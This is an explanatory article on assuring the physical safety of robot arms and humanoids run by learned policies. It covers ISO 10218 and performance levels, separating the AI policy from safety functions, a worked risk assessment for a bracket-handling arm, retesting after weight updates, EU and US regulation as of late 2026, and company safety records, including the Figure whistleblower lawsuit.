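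In Part 2, an application consists of the robot's end effector, workpieces, task program and intended use. A cell is the application plus whatever protects people from it, such as a fence, a scanner or the robot's own safety functions. An arm that may be safe to touch when handing over foam blocks at low speed is not safe to touch when handing over knives. Engineers therefore judge whether an application is collaborative, since a label such as "collaborative robot" on the arm is little evidence that people can work safely near it.

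The new edition includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, the source of the force and pressure limits. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own eventually. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision also incorporated two technical reports, one on end effectors and one on stations where people load and unload parts by hand.

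With a learned policy, the task program is a set of network weights, and the workpiece may be anything someone names in an instruction. The integrator has to narrow both down. If workers can say "pass me the box cutter" and the arm obeys, the application has changed, even with the same hardware.

These duties belong to whoever integrates the robot, including a factory that buys an arm, attaches a gripper and downloads a public VLA. Nelson Shea warns that many companies buy equipment and put it together themselves without realising that Part 2 applies to them.

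ISO also excludes from Part 2 hazards from moving the arm on a mobile platform and from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid. Its examples don't include hot tea, but an integrator should not assume that an arm meeting the standard can carry it safely.

### Performance levels

A speed limit protects people only if it works when the policy commands the arm to move too fast. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions by their average probability of dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act, for example when a speed monitor stops detecting the arm's motion.

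| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

An engineer can choose the level by asking whether the injury would be lasting, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A crushed finger at a busy workbench is a lasting injury with frequent exposure, so the safety function must meet level d if the worker could usually pull back in time, and level e if not. Level b is enough for a bruise that workers could usually avoid. Many safety functions on industrial robots have to reach level d.

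Ordinary electronics can achieve this through duplication. Suppose one channel of a speed monitor fails dangerously once in 30 years of continuous running, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Alone, it reaches only level b. Now add a second, identical channel and stop the arm whenever the two disagree. If λ is the failure rate of one channel and a fault can stay hidden for at most a time T, both channels fail within that time at a rate of about

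λ²T

With T at 24 hours, the rate is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But a single cause, such as a power surge, can disable both channels. If 2% of faults disable both, the rate rises to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still level e. Real calculations give higher rates because they account for faults that self-tests miss.

Duplication does not help in the same way with a neural network, because a network fails by giving wrong outputs for certain inputs, not by wearing out at a known rate. A second copy makes the same mistake on the same image. Two different networks would do better, but if they learned from similar data they probably share some errors, and there is no reference figure for how many.

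The remaining option is testing, where the rule for harmless runs in the previous section applies: after T hours without a dangerous failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/T per hour. Showing that the rate is below the upper limit for level d would take three million hours without such a failure, or 342 years for one arm. A hundred arms running day and night would need about three and a half years. If the company retrained the policy every month, it would need about 4,100 arms to finish testing each version before the next one came out.

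Large fleets could collect such figures after release. The International Federation of Robotics counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). If each worked eight hours a day, together they would pass three million hours in under two months, far more than a trial before release could collect. But these robots come from many makers and do different jobs, and their hours could count only if they ran the same software and someone recorded every dangerous failure.

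### Keeping the policy out of the safety functions

Designers usually keep the policy out of any function that has to reach a performance level. The policy sends its targets to the ordinary robot controller, while separate safety-rated electronics read the joint positions, calculate the arm's speed and compare it with fixed limits. If the arm exceeds a limit, these electronics stop it regardless of the targets the policy sends. Scanners and emergency stop buttons connect to the same electronics.

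The ordinary controller should have slightly stricter limits than the safety electronics. If the electronics stop the arm at 0.16 metres per second, the controller might cap its speed at 0.14. Otherwise small overshoots would keep triggering protective stops, and workers might look for a way to switch the safety function off.

Machine builders also distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts motor power at once. A category 1 stop brakes the arm with the motors and then cuts power, while a category 2 stop brakes it the same way but leaves the power on. An arm carrying an open container needs a category 1 or 2 stop to have any chance of avoiding a spill.

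With this design, the arm has to move slowly enough to be safe even under the worst command the policy could give. The design also covers only what the safety electronics can measure, which includes joint positions, speeds and perhaps forces, but not what the gripper is holding.

| Hazard | What the safety functions can still limit | What has to control the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid spills | Speed, and the area the arm may enter | Lids, cooler liquid, cups with more room at the top |
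| A part falls | Carrying height, and the area the arm may enter | A gripper that holds without power, safety shoes |
| A sharp part touches someone | Speed, and distance from people | Rounded edges, sheaths, a guard |
| The arm picks up the wrong object | Nothing specific | Keeping other objects out of its reach |

Most measures in the last column are ordinary physical ones, which are much easier to arrange on a production line than in a café.

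### Whether AI may perform a safety function

A safety function that recognised knives or hot tea could close part of this gap, but in practice it would need AI. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive but argues that safety systems should be independent of it.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people. It fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, and afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani want such systems to be tested in real working conditions and want investigators to be able to trace failures, but they don't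 ask for a ban.

The best argument for AI in safety functions is that the alternatives are crude. A floor-level laser scanner misses hands above the table, and it stops the arm for a trolley as well as for a person. A camera system like that of Thumm and colleagues needs to stop the arm less often, so workers have less reason to bypass the safeguard.

The risk depends largely on whether the AI can only add stops or can also cancel them. If it can only add stops, its misses leave people no worse off. Suppose it can also cancel a stop when it classifies whatever is approaching as a trolley. If people approach ten times an hour and the AI mistakes a person for a trolley once in 100,000 approaches, it makes a dangerous error about once every 10,000 hours. This rate is at the very bottom of level a. Level d would allow at most one such error in ten million approaches, and testers would need about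 30 million varied approaches without an error to show that the AI meets it. Until such evidence exists, AI of this kind should follow the same rule as a runtime monitor and only add caution.

### Assuring one installation

Suppose a factory wants an arm with a learned policy to take metal brackets from a bin and hand them to workers at a bench. The integrator first describes the application in writing. The brackets weigh up to half a kilogram and have rounded edges. The users are trained adults, and visitors stay behind a line on the floor. The integrator also records the gripper, the permitted instructions and the exact version of the policy.

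In the risk assessment, the integrator then considers everything people do near the arm, including filling the bin, picking up dropped brackets, cleaning and restarting after a fault. For each task, they ask what could injure someone, how badly and how often. Here the arm might trap a hand against the bench, strike a worker who leans forward, or drop a bracket on a foot. Workers should take part because they are likely to know, for instance, that people reach into the bin when the arm is slow.

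Engineers choose safeguards in a fixed order of preference. They first remove hazards by design, for example by leaving a gap under the arm so that it cannot pin a hand. They then add guards and safety functions, and use training and warning signs only for the remaining risk. At the bench, the safety electronics limit the arm to 0.16 metres per second, the calculated limit for an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms striking a resting hand. The arm may move faster near the bin if a scanner detects nobody within the protective distance.

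If the slow zone is 40 centimetres deep, an arm limited to 0.16 metres per second needs 2.5 seconds to cross it in each direction, so every handover takes at least five seconds. Someone will eventually ask to raise the limit, so the record should explain why it was set there. Whoever gets the request can then see what a higher speed would do to a trapped hand.

A bracket that falls one metre lands with 4.9 joules of energy. Safety-shoe toecaps rated for 200 joules easily withstand that impact, but they protect only the toes, so the arm should also keep the bracket away from the laps and hands of seated workers.

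The engineers then run contact tests with instruments that measure force and pressure. They replace the policy with a worst-case test program, which drives the arm into the instrument while it holds the heaviest bracket and keeps pushing after contact. They also unplug a sensor, cut the power during a handover and press the emergency stop at full speed. If the measurements stay within the limits, they will do so under any policy that runs on the same hardware with the same safety settings.

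Workers use the arm with the learned policy only after this, at first with a supervisor holding a stop button. Suppose the arm makes 200 handovers per shift for 20 shifts and hurts nobody. By the same rule as before, the integrator can conclude from those 4,000 handovers only that the arm injures someone less than about once in 1,300 handovers, which could still mean an injury every week. The trial is more useful for discovering things the risk assessment missed. For example, if the policy drops 12 brackets, workers bend down beside the arm 12 times, and the integrator can watch on video how they do it.

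Before the trial, the team should agree on its success criteria and on what would end it early, such as a contact above the limits or anyone bypassing a safeguard.

On release, the integrator hands over a manual. Nelson Shea says users should expect it to include the intended use, the limits of the arm's range of motion, installation, first-time set-up and recommended training. In the EU, whoever is legally the manufacturer of the finished machine also declares that it complies with the law and attaches the CE mark.

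After release, workers need a simple way to report near misses, and someone needs the authority to keep the arm switched off. After a serious event, the arm should stay off until the integrator has saved the logs. US employers must report a work-related death to the federal regulator within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. A bruise or a dropped bracket usually falls below that threshold, so only the factory's own records will show such events.

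### When the model weights change

A new set of weights invalidates some of this evidence and leaves the rest intact.

| Evidence | After new weights, same hardware and limits |
|---|---|
| Contact forces at the safety limits | Still valid |
| Stopping time and distance | Still valid for the same loads |
| Reliability of the safety functions | Still valid |
| Drops, wrong objects and failed handovers | Repeat |
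| Frequency of protective stops | Repeat |
| How workers behave around the arm | Watch again, since they may have learned to predict the old policy |

The right-hand column applies only if the update cannot change the safety settings. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. For this arm, the integrator should check that the update comes from the supplier, that it leaves the safety configuration unchanged, and that staff can restore the old version. It is sensible to update one arm first and repeat a few hundred handovers with a dummy hand before updating the others.

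A better policy can also create new risks. If the new version can pick up screwdrivers, workers will soon ask it for screwdrivers. The integrator then has to either block those instructions or revisit the risk assessment, since contact was acceptable partly because the brackets were rounded.

Similarly, under the EU Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine can be a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs, for example, new guards that require changes to its safety controls. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. An update that turned the bracket arm into a screwdriver arm might qualify, but a planned update within unchanged limits normally would not.

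### What a safety case adds

Risk assessments tend to become long tables that list a measure beside each hazard. A safety case sets out the reasoning that links each hazard to its measure. It starts with a claim, such as "the arm cannot press on a trapped hand with more than 140 newtons", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. For this claim, the evidence would be the contact measurements, the reliability calculation for the speed limit and the lock on the safety settings.

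Writing it out also exposes the assumptions. The claim that a bracket cannot cut anyone depends on the bin containing only rounded brackets. That depends on the person who fills it, and so far nothing in the example checks what goes in. A table with the entry "sharp edges: parts rounded" would have hidden this. With a learned policy, it is most useful to look for claims supported only by the policy's good behavior so far.

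UL 4600, a US standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, centres on a safety case. ISO 10218 requires a risk assessment and checks that the safeguards work. These are probably enough for a caged arm that runs a fixed program. A safety case is worth the extra work when the software changes often, because it shows which arguments each change affects.

A safety case can also make people overconfident. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. A team that has watched its robot work for months without trouble could easily make the same mistake. It helps to have someone outside the team whose job is to look for flaws in the safety case.

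### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rule or document | What it covers | State |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial arms and their applications | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
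| AI requirements within that regulation | High-risk AI in machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| US general duty clause | Hazards to employees | In force |
| NIOSH request for information | Humanoid robots at work | Open until 22 February 2027 |

**Standards in preparation.** A protective stop works differently on a robot that has to balance, because a humanoid falls if it loses power. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 470 joules, around 300 times what ISO's spring model allows a chest to absorb in a collision. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, and plans a second part on integrating them. There is no sign that the first part has moved beyond the committee draft since June.

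The draft excludes robots whose travel speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. This exclusion could matter because the International Federation of Robotics says humanoids often still need remote operation.

An arm in a café falls under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, instead of ISO 10218. The final draft of a new edition was in ISO's approval phase in June but does not appear to have been published yet, so the 2014 edition remains the reference. ISO 25874, which would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, is only a working draft.

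Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to produce those standards by 2028, including ones on capability testing and safety governance. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 September.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' summary *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated in July 2026, lists no postponement, and the Swedish research institute RISE gave the same date in its *Webinar* that autumn.

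An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 stopped the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own high-risk rules start on the same day for AI in other regulated products, and on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III.

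Because the EU machinery rules also apply in Northern Ireland, the British government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) explains when AI in a machine counts as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component, or its failure must be able to endanger people or property. The machine must also be on the regulation's list of products subject to outside assessment. A listed machine meets this condition even if its maker can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards. The department expects few products to qualify at present.

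A learned policy that moves an arm could well meet the first condition because its mistakes can hurt someone, although the memorandum treats AI used solely for automation as outside the rules. An ordinary industrial arm fails the second condition either way because it is not on the list. The list does include safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and these always need an outside assessor. Lawyers can still argue about whether a network with frozen weights is self-evolving. In any case, manufacturers have a strong legal reason to keep the policy separate from the safety functions.

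Ståhl and Romani object that the amendment leaves workers' protection uncertain until 2028. The amendment removed no protection already in force, because the high-risk duties for machinery had not yet started. The Machinery Regulation also has some requirements for self-evolving control systems, which must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. But it does not yet have equivalents of the AI Act's rules on training data and quality management.

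Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but for now they have very little to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

No US federal workplace standard deals specifically with robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on general rules, such as those for guarding machines and cutting off their energy before maintenance. The general duty clause also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but OSHA can cite such standards as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard and could have reduced it. These duties protect employees,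 so a café customer would have to rely on product liability and state law.

The industry association A3 has also finished a set of standards for industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the last part covers the duties of companies that use the robots.

On 23 November 2026, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) asked the public for evidence on humanoid robots. *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) describes its eight questions. These include which hazards matter most, how humanoids compare with other robots, and what tests would show how safe they are under realistic working conditions. NIOSH says experience with older robots may not carry over, partly because software can be updated or can adapt. NIOSH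 does research and does not issue binding rules, and the notice proposes no new ones. Comments should cite docket CDC-2026-1882.

### What companies have documented

Companies have published far more about what humanoids can do than about how safely they do it. Figure reported in November 2025 that its Figure 02 robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and loaded over 90,000 parts. The report gives cycle times, placement accuracy and the number of interventions, none of which measures the danger to people nearby. Even if nothing dangerous happened in those hours, they would show only that dangerous events occur less than once in about 400 hours, while performance level a, the lowest, requires at least 10,000 hours between them.

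Figure AI has since retired that model, and *F.02 Decommission* (2026) describes the robot's work at BMW and in logistics but gives no safety record. Agility Robotics said in 2025 that its Digit humanoid worked in areas separated from people, so that work is not evidence about safety in shared workspaces either.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021. Most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and far fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

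Nvidia, whose chips many robot makers use, extended its Halos safety programme from self-driving cars to robots in 2025. The programme combines hardware and software for building safety functions with an inspection laboratory that reviews customers' functional safety, cybersecurity and use of AI. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory. Such an inspection can show an integrator that a component is suitable for a safety function, but it cannot replace an assessment of the application, because Nvidia does not decide what the arm will carry or who will stand next to it.

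Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Newsio reports that Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after what his lawyers call his most direct safety complaints. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he says that Figure rejected several of his safety proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot* (Ngo, 2025) quotes his warning that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

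A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. *Leader spotlight* (2026), Modern Robotics & A.I.'s December profile of Figure's chief executive, still mentions the lawsuit, and there is no known ruling on whether the allegations are true.

Even if a court accepted the skull claim, it would establish little about whether the robots were safe. Ordinary industrial arms are also strong enough to kill, and factories use them every day behind guards. It matters more whether Figure had safety functions that kept its robots from using that strength near people, and how reliable those functions were. Judging this would require contact measurements, performance levels and a record of near misses, the same documents that the integrator of the bracket arm has to produce.
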